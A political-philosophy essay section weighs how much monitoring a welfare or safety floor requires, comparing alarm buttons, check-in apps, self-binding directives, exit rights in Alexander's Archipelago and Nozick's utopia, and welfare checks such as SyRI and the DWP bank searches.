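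People gave Fleming and Brayne many reasons for not calling for help. One kept the alarm pendant on the back of a chair. Another took it off at bedtime, fell out of reach of it, and lay on the floor all night until someone delivered a newspaper. A man pressed his, but a power cut the day before had disabled it. One woman was wearing hers but didn't press it because she feared being taken to hospital, the same fear that leads some therapy clients to hide suicidal thoughts. She spent a quarter of an hour shuffling to an armchair and pulled herself up.

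That woman used her liberty in the way that defenders of opt-in guarantees intend, while the person who lay on the floor all night needed rescue and didn't get it. A guarantor that relies on a button can't tell the two cases apart, because neither person pressed it.

### "Are You Dead?"

A regular check-in system raises an alarm when someone fails to check in. Sileme, a Chinese app for people who live alone, works this way. Its name means "Are You Dead?", and its English version is called Demumu. The user taps a green button once a day, and if she misses two days in a row, the app e-mails her emergency contact on the third (Ng, *‘Are You Dead?’*, 2026). According to Asia News Network's *Viral app in China bares ‘safety anxiety’ among solo dwellers* (2026), the app requires no login or personal data.

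Campaign Asia's *The app that asks 'Are you dead?' sparks copycat concerns* reports that the app appeared in May 2025 and was free at first. In January 2026 it reached the top of Apple's paid chart in China at 8 yuan, a little over a dollar, and imitators followed. By February it had users abroad, including a 57-year-old in Texas who told WYSU (2026) that "it's almost like someone cares".

Thousands of people enrolled without any state compelling them, which counts in favour of the opt-in reply. Even this little monitoring worried some people. A 32-year-old woman in Kunming told Newsday (2026) that she would try the app but feared a leak of details about its users, many of whom she assumed were women. A Shanghai designer in the same article wanted the app to help her relatives if she died alone, but did not expect it to save her life.

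A check-in app that e-mails a user's contacts after two missed days can be slow to report an emergency. Someone who checks in on Monday morning and breaks a hip that evening would miss Tuesday and Wednesday, and the e-mail would go out on Thursday. Sending it sooner would produce more false alarms. If a user forgets one day in twenty, at random, an alert after a single missed day would cause a false alarm every 20 days on average. The two-day rule reduces this to one every 420 days. A three-day rule would reduce it to one every 23 years, but would leave an injured user waiting another day. If 100 million people enrolled under the two-day rule, their contacts would receive about 240,000 false alarms a day. More frequent check-ins would shorten the delay, but someone who had to answer every hour would feel watched.

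A check-in protects against captivity better than a button does, because a captor can't stop the alarm by taking his victim's phone away. But he can tap the green button himself. To prevent that, the app would have to confirm that the victim was the one tapping and that nobody was forcing her, which requires much more information than a tap.

### Sensors

Fleming and Brayne suggested automatic fall detectors for people too confused to call for help. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a later review of research in hospitals and long-term care, concluded that the evidence does not confirm that detection systems reduce falls or injuries. Only one of nine studies that counted falls found a significant benefit.

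The time people spend on the floor is a better test of a rescue service than the number of falls, because a detector that responds to a fall comes too late to prevent it. *Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection* describes a system that used continuous video and AI to alert staff to falls in six Californian homes for people with memory loss. Residents spent less time on the ground, but the researchers compared successive periods in the same homes instead of assigning rooms at random, so other changes in care may explain part of the improvement.

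Cameras record more than falls, but engineers can limit what they show. *Assessment of an automated telesurveillance system on the incidence of serious falls* describes a randomised trial of video alerts in nursing homes. The system ran only from eight in the evening to seven in the morning and showed staff a still image. Anyone who wanted to see the recording of a fall needed permission from a committee. The system also switched off when staff entered and signalled their presence, so that it did not film them or authorised visitors. Without such a precaution, it is harder to claim that opt-in monitoring wrongs nobody, because a woman who puts a microphone in her kitchen has consented for herself but not for her lodger or her sister.

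People who enrol may also fail to use the device. *Accuracy, Usability, and Adherence of Smartwatches for Atrial Fibrillation Detection* cites an earlier study in which 43% of the participants who received a smartwatch to monitor their heart rhythm never sent any data. In the newer trial, participants had intensive training and technical support, and all of them wore the watch for at least two days. Nobody has to remember to wear fixed sensors, but they have blind spots and can't monitor people outside the home, as *Opportunities to Digitally Enable Falls Prevention in Older Adults* points out.

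### Permission to overrule a later refusal

A sensor can alert helpers, but the person they come to help may send them away. A Ulysses contract lets her decide in advance that they should come in anyway. The name comes from Homer's hero, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song and survive, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders to release him.

Psychiatrists already use such contracts, usually called self-binding directives. In the Netherlands, a patient aged 16 or over can write one with the professional who treats her (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*). An independent physician must confirm that she is able to make the decision. The document must state when involuntary treatment should begin, how long it may last and when it must stop. German law does not let patients order their own future coercion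 this way.

In a survey of people with bipolar disorder, 77% of 932 respondents thought a self-binding statement was a good idea (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*). Most of those who explained their approval wrote that illness distorts their thinking. Of the 65 people who explained why they rejected such statements, 26 considered their thinking valid even when they were unwell. The response rate was under 6%, so people who care about advance planning may be overrepresented.

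Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008, but very few patients complete one and doctors rarely act on them, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023). Doctors and patients often don't know about the directives or lack help in writing them, and legal authorisation can take more than four weeks, which is too slow in a crisis. The few interviewed patients who had a directive mostly valued it. One said their condition never becomes dangerous enough for compulsory admission under the ordinary rules, so only the directive makes early treatment possible.

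It is hard for a guarantor to tell a person whose judgement has failed from one who has changed her mind. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* argues that a Ulysses contract is justified when someone expects a period of impaired judgement, but that this justification does not extend to consent that can't be withdrawn. On that view, the guarantor may hold someone to the contract during a manic episode, but not because they have grown tired of being watched. The distinction is less clear in practice because, as *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes, such contracts are usually meant to apply when the patient is most likely still legally competent.

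The danger would be smaller if the contract expired every year and the person could revoke it whenever she was well. During an episode she would still be subject to a power she could not control, but she would have set its terms and could end it afterwards. She would have far more control than the patients in Allegheny County had.

### When someone else makes the choice

A violent husband has a reason to keep his wife from being enrolled. He can forbid her to sign up or force her to cancel. The guarantor would then stop watching the house because it had received a formally valid cancellation.

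Scholten and colleagues compared three countries and found that patients, relatives and professionals in all of them worried about similar pressure on people who write self-binding directives. They suggest including a trusted person or a neutral party, such as a support worker who has been a patient. A neutral party is safer here, because the trusted person may be the husband.

The guarantor could also make it impossible to prove whether anyone is enrolled. Secret ballots protect voters the same way, because a bully can't punish a vote he can't check. The wife could cancel in front of her husband and re-enrol in private, or use a cancellation code that secretly leaves the protection on. This works well if the protection runs on a phone she carries anyway, but badly if it needs a pendant or a wall camera.

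Secrecy doesn't help a woman who is never alone, or one whose captor locked her up before she could enrol. To protect them, the guarantor would have to ask each person in private, perhaps once a year, whether they wanted to be covered. For 8 billion people, that means about 22 million conversations a day, which a superintelligence could presumably manage. But the interviews would have to be compulsory, like the inspections that check for missed cases, so the guarantor would need the power to enforce them against everyone. An annual conversation is a much lighter burden than constant monitoring, but it would still fall on people who never signed up for anything.

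### When refusing looks suspicious

Even if nobody bullies them, people may enrol because of what others would conclude if they didn't. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) explains this with an example from economics. A seller has a sealed crate that holds up to a hundred oranges. She may stay silent about the number, but may not lie. If she has a hundred, she says so, because the buyer would take silence to mean fewer. Once sellers with a hundred disclose, silence means at most ninety-nine, so sellers with ninety-nine disclose too. The same reasoning continues down to the seller with a single orange, so every seller discloses despite having the right to stay silent.

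Peppet saw the beginnings of this in car insurance, where some drivers accepted an electronic monitor in return for a discount of up to 25%. If enough careful drivers accept, insurers can treat everyone else as careless. He also quotes an executive whose company was installing iris scanners in León, Mexico. The executive predicted that opting out "puts more of a flag on you than just being part of the system".

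Under an opt-in floor, someone with a happy household might enrol partly to show that he has nothing to hide. Suppose that one home in 100,000 contains a captive and that every captor refuses monitoring. If half of all other households also refuse, about one refusing home in 50,000 contains a captive, so refusal is almost no evidence of wrongdoing. If only 1% of the others refuse, the figure rises to about one in 1,000, and if only 0.1% refuse, it rises to about one in 100. Neighbours then have some reason to suspect those who refuse, although about 99% of them are innocent. Each household that enrols therefore makes it a little harder for the rest to refuse.

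Peppet doesn't think unraveling is inevitable. It slows when disclosure is expensive or hard to verify, and norms can hold it back. He borrows Richard Posner's example of good-looking people, who could advertise their looks by going naked but generally don't. If many respected people declined monitoring on principle, refusing would carry less stigma.

A law that forbids employers to ask whether an applicant has enrolled does little, because enrolled applicants will volunteer the information. Forbidding applicants to mention it would restrict their speech. Peppet prefers rules against using the information, such as the 2008 American law that bars insurers from using genetic information. Such rules are hard to pass, partly because they restrict people who would gain from disclosure. Congress considered the 2008 law for over a decade. A similar law could stop insurers, landlords and courts from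 holding a refusal against anyone, but it could hardly stop a neighbour or a prospective wife from doing so.

Making enrolment impossible to prove would help more, since nobody could then set themselves apart by enrolling. Peppet mentions a similar proposal for presidents to keep encrypted diaries that even they could not open, so that nobody could infer guilt from a president's refusal to hand one over.

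The guarantor itself would still know who had refused. If it watched those households more closely, signing up would not really be voluntary. But captors could protect themselves by declining if the guarantor did not treat refusal as a possible sign of captivity. Without other evidence to distinguish captors from innocent refusers, no rule about the use of refusals can both leave the innocent alone and find the captives.

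### People who never choose

Many people will never get round to enrolling or refusing. Suppose 10% of people care enough to sign up, 10% care enough to leave if enrolled automatically, and 80% accept whatever arrangement they find. The guarantee then covers 10% of people if the default is to be unwatched, and 90% if the default is to be watched. People's wishes are the same in both cases, so whoever sets the default decides for the 80%.

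The survey of people with bipolar disorder and the Dutch experience suggest that the gap between approving of an arrangement and signing up for it can be large, although the two come from different countries. Automatic enrolment would close much of that gap, but someone who has never thought about the monitoring has consented to it only in a weak sense.

Asking everyone directly, with no box ticked in advance, would produce better consent. The guarantor would still need a default for people who don't answer, but it would apply to fewer people. The default could also vary with how intrusive the measure is. Most people would accept an alarm button on their phone, but very few would accept a camera in their bedroom because they had ignored a letter. A society could provide the button automatically and reserve sensors and Ulysses contracts for people who ask for them.

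### Who enrols

People who worry about misfortune may be more likely to sign up for an opt-in floor than people who will suffer it. Old people are presumably more likely to die alone at home, but most of those who downloaded the app "Are You Dead?" were young, according to Global Voices' *Viral app 'Are You Dead Yet?' unveils the anxiety and pain* (2026). Fleming and Brayne found that people who had no alarm, or didn't wear the one they had, often saw alarms as irrelevant because they did not expect to fall. Van Melle and colleagues list patients' lack of insight into their illness among the barriers to self-binding directives.

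Need also appears to increase enrolment. *Older people's use of personal fall alarms* describes an English survey of 3,091 people in which alarm users were older than non-users and reported more falls. Women aged 85 and over, the neediest group, were the most likely to have an alarm, but only 19.2% of them did.

If 60% of the population in the worked example enrolled but only 40% of the 800,000 people below the floor did, the guarantor would watch 4.8 billion people and could find at most 320,000 of those who needed help. If 80% of the people below the floor enrolled, it would still miss 160,000.

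A patient guarantor could raise these numbers by visiting people, explaining the device and helping them use it, as the smartwatch trial did. It could also offer help that involves no monitoring, such as teaching people to get up after a fall so that nobody else needs to know about it. *Comparing the impact of active floor-rise training with video demonstration* describes a pilot trial in which three to five training sessions enabled every participant to get up from the floor unaided. However, the participants already attended exercise classes and were probably fitter than Fleming and Brayne's nonagenarians.

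Persuading people to enrol works least well for those who cannot enrol on their own. A captive cannot enrol, and a young child or someone with advanced dementia can be enrolled only if another person, who may be the one mistreating them, decides for them.

### An offer to everyone

An opt-in floor is guaranteed only to people who enrol and merely offered to everyone else. A defender might say this is enough, because anyone who turns down protection accepts the risk of falling below the floor. That fully answers the hermit's complaint, but it doesn't apply to the wife who cancelled under threat or the woman in the cellar, because neither chose to go without protection.

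The reply therefore works for hazards that people can foresee and decide about themselves, such as falls, poverty and some kinds of illness, but it fails for hazards in which one person controls another. These include the worst things a low floor is meant to prevent. To prevent them, the guarantor would have to check that everyone was free to accept the offer, whether or not they had agreed to be checked.

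## A guaranteed way out

A narrower promise might need much less checking. The guarantor could promise every adult an exit option, an assured and affordable way to leave a household or community for somewhere acceptable, and promise nothing about the lives of people who stay. It wouldn't need to know who is hungry, ill or miserable, because anyone who found life unbearable could leave. A man could fast in a monastery and a couple could shout at each other without anyone watching them, as long as they were free to leave.

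An exit guarantee would also remove a major source of false alarms, because a detector would not have to tell a religious fast from starvation. The man who is fasting would make that judgement himself.

### Archipelago and its world government

The blogger Scott Alexander described a world built on this idea in his essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In it, a wizard reveals a group of unsettled islands and gives a ship to anyone who can gather enough like-minded friends to start a self-sustaining colony. Traditionalist conservatives set up a colony that allows only wholesome films. Followers of Ayn Rand set up one with no regulations on business, and people who want to lose weight set up one that bans open boxes of donuts from the doctors' lounge. Each community can be as strict with its members as its charter allows.

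A united government, UniGov, stops the communities from invading one another, from polluting one another, and from broadcasting to people who want to be left alone. It also enforces freedom of movement. In Alexander's example, a couple in a conservative Christian colony have a daughter who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. As soon as she wants to leave, she can go to a nearby UniGov embassy and get a free flight to a community that suits her. If anyone blocks her way, threatens her family or uses the slightest coercion to keep her, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". People with nowhere particular to go can move to the capital, which UniGov runs itself and which admits everyone. (UniGov has further rules for children, who may be too young to know that they can ask.)

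UniGov needs different information for each of these duties.

| Duty | What UniGov has to know | Whom or what it has to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Fly out anyone who asks | Who is asking, and whether someone is forcing her to | People who come to an embassy |
| Keep the way to the embassy open | Whether anyone is locked in, guarded or turned back | Roads, gates and any building that could hold a prisoner |
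| Punish threats | What people say to those who want to leave, and to their relatives | In principle, every private conversation |
| Keep the capital open | Whether officials turn anyone away | The capital's own officials |
| Tax people who use a community's expensive schools and then move away | Where people have lived, what they received there and perhaps why they left | Everyone who moves |

The tax is Alexander's answer to parents who would settle in a high-tax community until their children finished school. He suggests that such people might pay the extra tax to UniGov, because it would be wrong to make the daughter subsidise the colony that oppressed her.

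UniGov can do all this by monitoring whether people can leave, without knowing whether they are hungry or sad, which greatly reduces the monitoring needed. How much remains depends on what counts as preventing someone from leaving. If only locks and guards count, UniGov has to know about buildings, including their cellars. If the slightest coercion counts, it has to know, for example, that a father told his daughter over dinner that her mother would lose her job if the daughter left. To detect that, UniGov would need a microphone in the kitchen, just as it would to enforce a floor of physical safety.

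A severe penalty could replace some of the monitoring. As in Becker's model of crime, even a small chance of losing the whole city might deter a colony's rulers from posting guards at the embassy. It would do less to deter a husband who has locked up his wife and expects nobody to find out. The penalty would also fall on people who obstructed nobody, possibly including the wife. Neighbours who discovered her would have reason to free her quietly, but also to help hide her.

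### Nozick, Kukathas and Hirschman

The blog Survey & Range treats Archipelago as one of several versions of an old idea, alongside Nozick's utopia and *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) by the political theorist Chandran Kukathas. Citizens in such a world must have a right to exit, which, according to the blog, greatly complicates the idea.

Nozick presented his version in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He asked readers to imagine creating any world they liked, on the condition that every rational inhabitant may leave for a world of their own imagining. He used "association" for a world that everyone may leave, and "east-berlin" for a world that some people may not leave. An association is stable if no member can imagine another stable association that they would rather join. A tyrant cannot have a stable association, because his subjects would all move to a copy of it without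 him. More generally, an association is unstable if some smaller group of its members would all be better off on their own.

The same reasoning explains why some people would find it hard to leave. An association admits a newcomer only if its members are at least as well off with her as without her, or

U(admitting her) ≥ U(excluding her).

Suppose a carpenter's work would be worth 100 to a village. Other villages want her too, so they bid until she receives nearly 100. A sick man whose care would cost a village 30 more than he contributes gets no offers, unless the members enjoy his company enough to make up the difference or already believe in equal shares for everyone. So he may have nowhere to go, even though he has the same right to leave as the carpenter.

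Alexander's capital solves this problem because it has to admit the sick man. But life there must also be acceptable, or he would only exchange one misery for another. Someone has to make sure people there do not starve, so UniGov would still have to decide how to uphold a welfare floor, though only in one city.

Nozick acknowledged that real people face moving costs, may not know what other communities exist, and may belong to communities that deliberately keep them ignorant. He therefore had a central authority enforce the right to leave. He did not settle what a person may take with her, whether she owes anything for her education, what happens to her family obligations, or whether she may leave to escape punishment. He also believed a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. An exit guarantee could not allow this, because a captor could then show the guarantor a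 contract he had forced his victim to sign.

Kukathas is more willing than most liberals to leave communities alone. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin cites him for the view that even groups that violate their members' individual rights are entitled to be left alone. Her 1997 essay on the subject appears in Italian as *Multiculturalismo e femminismo. Il multiculturalismo danneggia le donne?* According to *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022), the "exit right solution" purports to leave the choice to each member. That spares officials from deciding whether a religion oppresses women, but only if each woman is able to choose.

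Alexander expects exit to also help people who stay. If workers can leave for the communally owned factory down the road, he thinks, employers will have to let the rest unionise. The economist Albert Hirschman gave a reason for doubt in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He distinguished exit, leaving a failing organisation, from voice, staying and trying to change it. When leaving is easy, the people who would have complained most effectively may be the first to go. If the ten boldest women leave a village, the others have fewer allies, and their husbands may become stricter.

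Some leaders understand that a way out would weaken their control. Okin quotes the elder of a small polygamous Jewish community in Yemen, who said that if the community moved to Israel, the men would lose their hold on their daughters, wives and sisters. A leader who thinks this way might respond to an exit guarantee by relaxing his rules, or by making sure the women never learn about it.

### A wife with no money

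In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), Okin developed her objection to exit rights, arguing that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to.

Suppose a wife has no money of her own and no friends outside her community. UniGov pays for her flight, but she also needs somewhere to live, a way to earn money, and protection if her husband follows her. Okin notes that in some places where families practise clitoridectomy or force girls to marry, many women have no affordable alternative to marriage. A husband there may be able to keep his wife without locking the door or threatening anyone, in which case UniGov has nobody to punish for obstructing her.

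She may even stay by choice. *Oppression By Choice* (Cudd, 1994) begins with Marx's description of a worker who is "compelled to sell himself of his own free-will". Cudd examines circumstances that would lead any rational person to make the same choice. If the wife expects to be destitute in the capital, staying is sensible, and asking only whether she chose freely would reveal little about her situation.

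Leaving can also mean losing everything a person has worked for. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), two Hutterites, members of a Christian group that holds property in common, sued for a share of their colony's assets after it expelled them. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected their claim out of respect for the group's religious autonomy. Nozick suggested that before joining a community, people could demand a contract that compensates them if it later changes its rules, and use the money to leave. That would not help the wife if she was born in the community and never negotiated a contract.

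Economic dependence may also make leaving harder. EverythingWrongWithSSC argues in *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star* that self-sustaining communities would have to be large, especially if they supplied modern luxuries, and that people would stay in oppressive ones because they depended on the goods. Alexander also has doubts about exit. Americans can already move to another state by getting into a car and renting a room, he points out, yet few do so for political reasons because they have homes, friends, relatives and jobs where they are. He wrote that Archipelago "doesn't look like a practical solution for real problems", though he thought it worth moving a little in that direction.

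Still, a rich society could do a good deal for this wife without watching her at home. It could give her training, company and a flat in the capital at an address her husband can't discover. An income of her own would help her prepare, provided he didn't take it. It could also let her try life in the capital for a month before deciding. Alexander's communities control their own immigration, so UniGov would have to require them to take back people who had left on a trial visit. Otherwise she would risk never seeing her sisters again just by making the visit.

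These measures would make the exit option expensive, but UniGov would need to know only about people who asked to use it. The measures might also strengthen the position of wives who never left, as a welfare floor would. Okin's objection is therefore partly an argument for a more generous exit option. But that option would still fail if a husband prevented his wife from reaching the embassy.

### Someone who believes that leaving is a sin

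Suppose a woman believes, because her parents taught her, that she will go to hell if she leaves her community. A free flat elsewhere would be no use to her. Her life is miserable, but she tells UniGov she wants to stay. If UniGov guarantees only a way out, it has kept its promise to her, though her misery might be a reason to intervene under a guaranteed welfare floor.

Outsiders are often wrong when they conclude that someone like her has been brainwashed. In *Varied Moral World*, his reply to Okin's 1997 essay, Parekh describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear the headscarf, partly to reassure their conservative parents that school would not corrupt them and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. Many French feminists saw the girls' headscarves only as subordination.

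The guarantor could at least correct factual mistakes. If the woman's elders have told her that everyone outside is starving, her decision to stay rests on a falsehood, and a short film about the capital might change her mind. If she knows how people live there and still thinks it would be wicked to join them, the guarantor could change her mind only by arguing against her religion. A guarantor that did this to every unhappy believer would be a tireless missionary, and few religious communities would feel that they had been left alone.

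Alexander's rules make even the factual corrections difficult. UniGov lets each community decide how much information it receives from outside, and it forbids others to broadcast to one that objects. A colony can use this rule to keep out television, but elders can also use it to keep people from hearing about the embassy. UniGov's lessons for children are meant to fill the gap, but an adult who missed or forgot them would know only what her neighbours told her. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* adds that people whose parents neglected their education may grow up unprepared to live anywhere else. Nozick himself opposed compulsory information programmes for people who want to join or found a community, because he considered them paternalistic.

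The exit reply therefore gives up part of the welfare floor, since it offers nothing to people who are miserable, know they could leave, and refuse. Many liberals would accept this because they think adults may choose hard lives for religious reasons. It is harder to accept if the woman's upbringing left her unable to consider leaving. But the guarantor would have to examine her beliefs closely to find out, which an exit guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary.

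### One private hour a year

An embassy helps only people who can get to it. The guarantor could instead visit everyone in private once a year, much as it would have to under an opt-in guarantee. Each visit would last an hour, and the guarantor would immediately take away anyone who asked to leave.

An hour a year is about 0.01% of a person's life. The guarantor wouldn't have to watch anyone during the other 8,759 hours. Even in the private hour, people could decide what to tell it, and the hermit could stay silent until it left.

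The drawback of yearly contact is delay. If a man takes a captive on a random day, her next hour of contact is equally likely to come at any time in the following year, so she waits six months on average. With n evenly spaced contacts a year, the average wait is 1/(2n) years. Monthly contact cuts the wait to about two weeks but is twelve times as intrusive.

Suppose 100,000 people became captives each year and each went free at her next contact. The number in captivity at any moment would be the number taken each year multiplied by the average wait for that contact, in years.

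| Contact | Hours per person per year | Average wait | People in captivity at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 | 6 months | 50,000 |
| Monthly | 12 | 15 days | 4,200 |
| Weekly | 52 | 3.5 days | 960 |
| Daily | 365 | 12 hours | 140 |

The first few extra contacts account for most of the reduction in captives. Going from yearly to monthly contact takes 11 more hours from each person and reduces the number of captives by nearly 46,000. Going from monthly to weekly takes another 40 hours from each person and reduces the number by only about 3,200.

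How often to contact people depends on how bad captivity is compared with an unwanted conversation. If one contact does harm c, a year of captivity does harm h, and a person's chance of becoming a captive in a given year is r, then with n contacts a year the expected harm per person per year is cn + rh/(2n). This is smallest when n = √(rh/2c). In the example, r is 1 in 80,000. Someone who thought a year of captivity was a million times as bad as one contact would choose 2.5 contacts a year. Monthly contact would be justified only if a year of captivity were about 23 million times as bad. Some people would reject the calculation because it lets many small annoyances outweigh one person's captivity.

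The contacts could also be shorter and more frequent. Twelve five-minute conversations take the same hour a year and reduce the average wait to two weeks. Five minutes is enough to ask whether someone wants to leave, but it may not be enough for a frightened woman to decide that she can trust the answer she gets. If she fears for her sister, the guarantor would have to be able to protect the sister within minutes too.

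Captors would adapt to the schedule. A man who knew that a woman's hour was on 1 March could abduct her on 2 March and expect to keep her for a year. Random contacts that averaged one a year would make planning harder, but her average wait would rise to twelve months, and about one captive in seven would wait more than two years, whereas a fixed date limits the wait to a year. Knowing that they would certainly be discovered within a year might also deter many men from taking captives, and the numbers in the table would then fall.

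Periodic contact limits how long someone can be trapped, but it doesn't prevent short crimes. If a captor kills his victim after three months, there is only a one-in-four chance that a yearly contact falls within that time. A week of torture would usually be over before the next contact. A guarantee with these gaps is weaker than "nobody is tortured", though it may still be worth having.

The guarantor would still need a standing power to intervene. It would have to keep a list of everyone alive and search houses for people who missed their hour. A captive nobody had recorded would never get her hour. But this power would be much easier to limit than a general mandate to keep people well. A court could check afterwards whether the person had missed her hour and whether the search had stopped once the guarantor found her, without having to judge how miserable she was.

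### Leaving the guarantor

People can leave any community in the Archipelago, but they cannot leave UniGov. Tegmark's benevolent dictator likewise lets people move between sectors of the Earth, but it rules all of them, and Yudkowsky's Sysop covers the whole solar system. The hermit would most like to get away from the institution that makes every other exit possible.

Suppose the guarantor set aside an island that it promised never to enter. The hermit could move there and have no more yearly hours. A captor could take his captive there too, so the guarantor would have to interview everyone before they boarded the boat. After that, one islander might enslave another, or someone might change his mind about staying. If nobody watched the rest of the island, a boat at the shore would let the person who changed his mind return, but a prisoner held inland couldn't reach it. To know whether everyone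 could reach the boat, the guarantor would have to contact the islanders regularly, which is what they had moved there to avoid.

The island could have no way back, and people could agree to this when they moved there. Their agreement would be close to the slavery contract Nozick was willing to allow, and it could not bind people born on the island. The islanders might also build weapons or another superintelligence, as Yudkowsky feared.

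People might instead choose among several guarantors, as they choose among insurers. A woman who disliked one guarantor's manner, or didn't trust it with her secrets, could move to another. But a captor would force his victim to choose the laxest one, so every guarantor would have to meet the same minimum standard for private contact and for protecting anyone who asked to leave. People could switch guarantors more easily, but they couldn't opt out of that minimum or live without a guarantor.

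If people can't leave, they need some other way to control the guarantor, which in Hirschman's terms means voice. Alexander says little about this. EverythingWrongWithSSC asks who would control UniGov's military, finds no checks and balances, and complains that people pay taxes to a government in which they have no say. Nozick knew that a central authority strong enough to protect exit would itself need controls, but he referred readers to the existing literature on federations and the separation of powers. Those controls assume that citizens can understand and remove officials, but they may be unable to do either with a superintelligent guarantor.

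*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, on the blog Unifixion, argues that UniGov should protect exit and do nothing else. It compares UniGov to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tries to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and argues that the agency has had some success because it doesn't also promote feminism or gay rights in the countries it inspects. Alexander's UniGov also polices pollution and broadcasts, and collects taxes. A guarantor limited to the private hour would have a narrower mandate than either version, but someone would still have to hold it to those limits. The guarantor would also still visit the hermit once a year, on whatever island he chose, to ask whether he wanted to leave.

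## Giving resources to everyone without checks

A guarantor that promised the hermit resources instead of an outcome would not have to visit him. It could pay everyone the same sum and promise nothing about how they fared afterwards. This would remove step 1 of the enforcement objection, the promise to act whenever someone would otherwise fall below the floor, so the guarantor would have no cases to detect and no rescues to carry out.

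Many existing welfare benefits come with conditions, and officials watch claimants to make sure they meet them. These eligibility checks keep out people who don't qualify, so they have no purpose if everyone does. The detection that a guarantee needs is different because it finds people who are in trouble, including those who never asked for help.

### A caseworker at the door

In 1969 Barbara James lived in New York City with her two-year-old son on Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), a cash benefit for poor families. State rules required a caseworker to visit recipients at home at least once every three months. James offered to answer reasonable questions anywhere except at home, and the city moved to stop her payments. She sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, in *Wyman v. James* (1971).

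The majority held that the visit was not a search, because James could refuse it and would lose only her benefit. They thought that even if it was a search, it was reasonable, because the caseworker gave several days' notice, could not force her way in and was not investigating a crime. They compared the public to a private donor, who expects to know how his gift is used, and James to a taxpayer who won't produce proof of a deduction and therefore pays more tax.

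Twelve other recipients described the visits less favorably, saying that caseworkers mostly came without notice, embarrassed them in front of guests and sometimes asked very personal questions while their children listened.

Justice William Douglas, who dissented, thought the real question was whether the government could use its money to "buy up" constitutional rights. The government paid farmers almost $4 billion in 1969, partly for not growing crops, and he doubted that anyone would treat a rich cotton farmer this way. He also quoted another judge's figure of more than half a billion dollars a year for administering and policing AFDC.

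James was formally free to refuse the visit, just as someone can cancel an opt-in guarantee. But she said that she and her son had no other income, so refusing would have left them without money for food and rent.

The visits also checked on the child's welfare, to which the majority gave great weight. They noted that the case file recorded a fractured skull and a possible rat bite, though they did not blame his mother for either. A caseworker who comes to see whether a family still qualifies may also notice that a child is hurt. If the state had paid James without conditions, she would have kept her privacy, but one fewer outsider would have seen the boy at home.

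### Linked records and bank accounts

Officials can now do much of this checking without leaving the office. In 2005 Dutch authorities began a project called Waterproof, which used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. A claimant with an undeclared partner is likely to use more water than one who lives alone. A later system, SyRI, could combine government records on work, taxes, fines, property, housing and many other matters. Its risk model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs, and the ministry could send investigators a report on anyone whose score passed a threshold.

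SyRI's legal basis violated the right to respect for private life, according to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). The judges accepted that benefit fraud was serious enough to justify linking people's records, but they objected to the secrecy. The government did not disclose the model or the warning signs it used, and it did not tell people that it had processed their data or reported them to investigators. People could not contest a score without knowing how the model produced it, and the court could not tell whether the model was fair.

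The government had also used SyRI only in what it called "problem districts". The court saw a risk that the system would link people to fraud because they were poor or had an immigrant background. According to the American Society of International Law, Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, had warned the judges that SyRI threatened the rights of the poorest in particular.

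In Britain, the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the Department for Work and Pensions order banks to search accounts that receive Universal Credit, Pension Credit, or Employment and Support Allowance. A bank might look for savings above £16,000, the usual limit for Universal Credit, or for signs that a claimant has stayed abroad longer than the rules allow. It may share claimants' names, their account details and the reason it flagged the account, but not what they buy.

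The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) issued its first notice to banks on 26 October 2026 and is testing the system before any wider use, according to IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?*. The DWP expects to save £1.2 billion by 2030/31, according to its *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*. It estimates that undeclared savings and time abroad led to £1.5 billion in wrong payments of Universal Credit and Pension Credit in 2025-26. If the savings came evenly over five years, they would be £240 million a year, about a sixth of that amount.

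The British scheme has safeguards that SyRI lacked. The benefit rules behind the searches are public, an independent reviewer must report to Parliament each year, and officials may not stop anyone's benefit on the bank's information alone. But in the Department for Work and Pensions' *Government response to the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act* (2026), ministers refused to publish the exact criteria that banks will use, because they could help fraudsters avoid detection.

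Sullivan, in *Benefits and banks*, adds that nobody tells account holders about a search, and that people the DWP clears after a match may never learn of it. The searches will also pick up some people who claim nothing, such as landlords who receive a tenant's rent directly from the state, though the DWP says it will destroy their data. Sullivan also worries about claimants whose savings only look too high. For example, someone might hold £20,000 in trust for a sister, and the DWP's code of practice doesn't mention trusts. A claimant can't appeal against a suspension of payments while officials resolve this.

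The banks do most of this searching by computer, so under some theories of privacy, only the customers they report to officials lose any privacy.

The DWP has reasons for these checks. Overpayments cost almost £10 billion a year, claimants' own statements are often the only evidence it has, and a claimant whose mistake is found early has less to pay back. These are good reasons as long as the benefit has a savings limit. The state pension, which depends on age and contributions instead of savings, is outside the scheme, and ministers cannot add it by regulation. A pensioner who receives only the state pension therefore doesn't have to justify her bank balance, unlike one who also receives Pension Credit.

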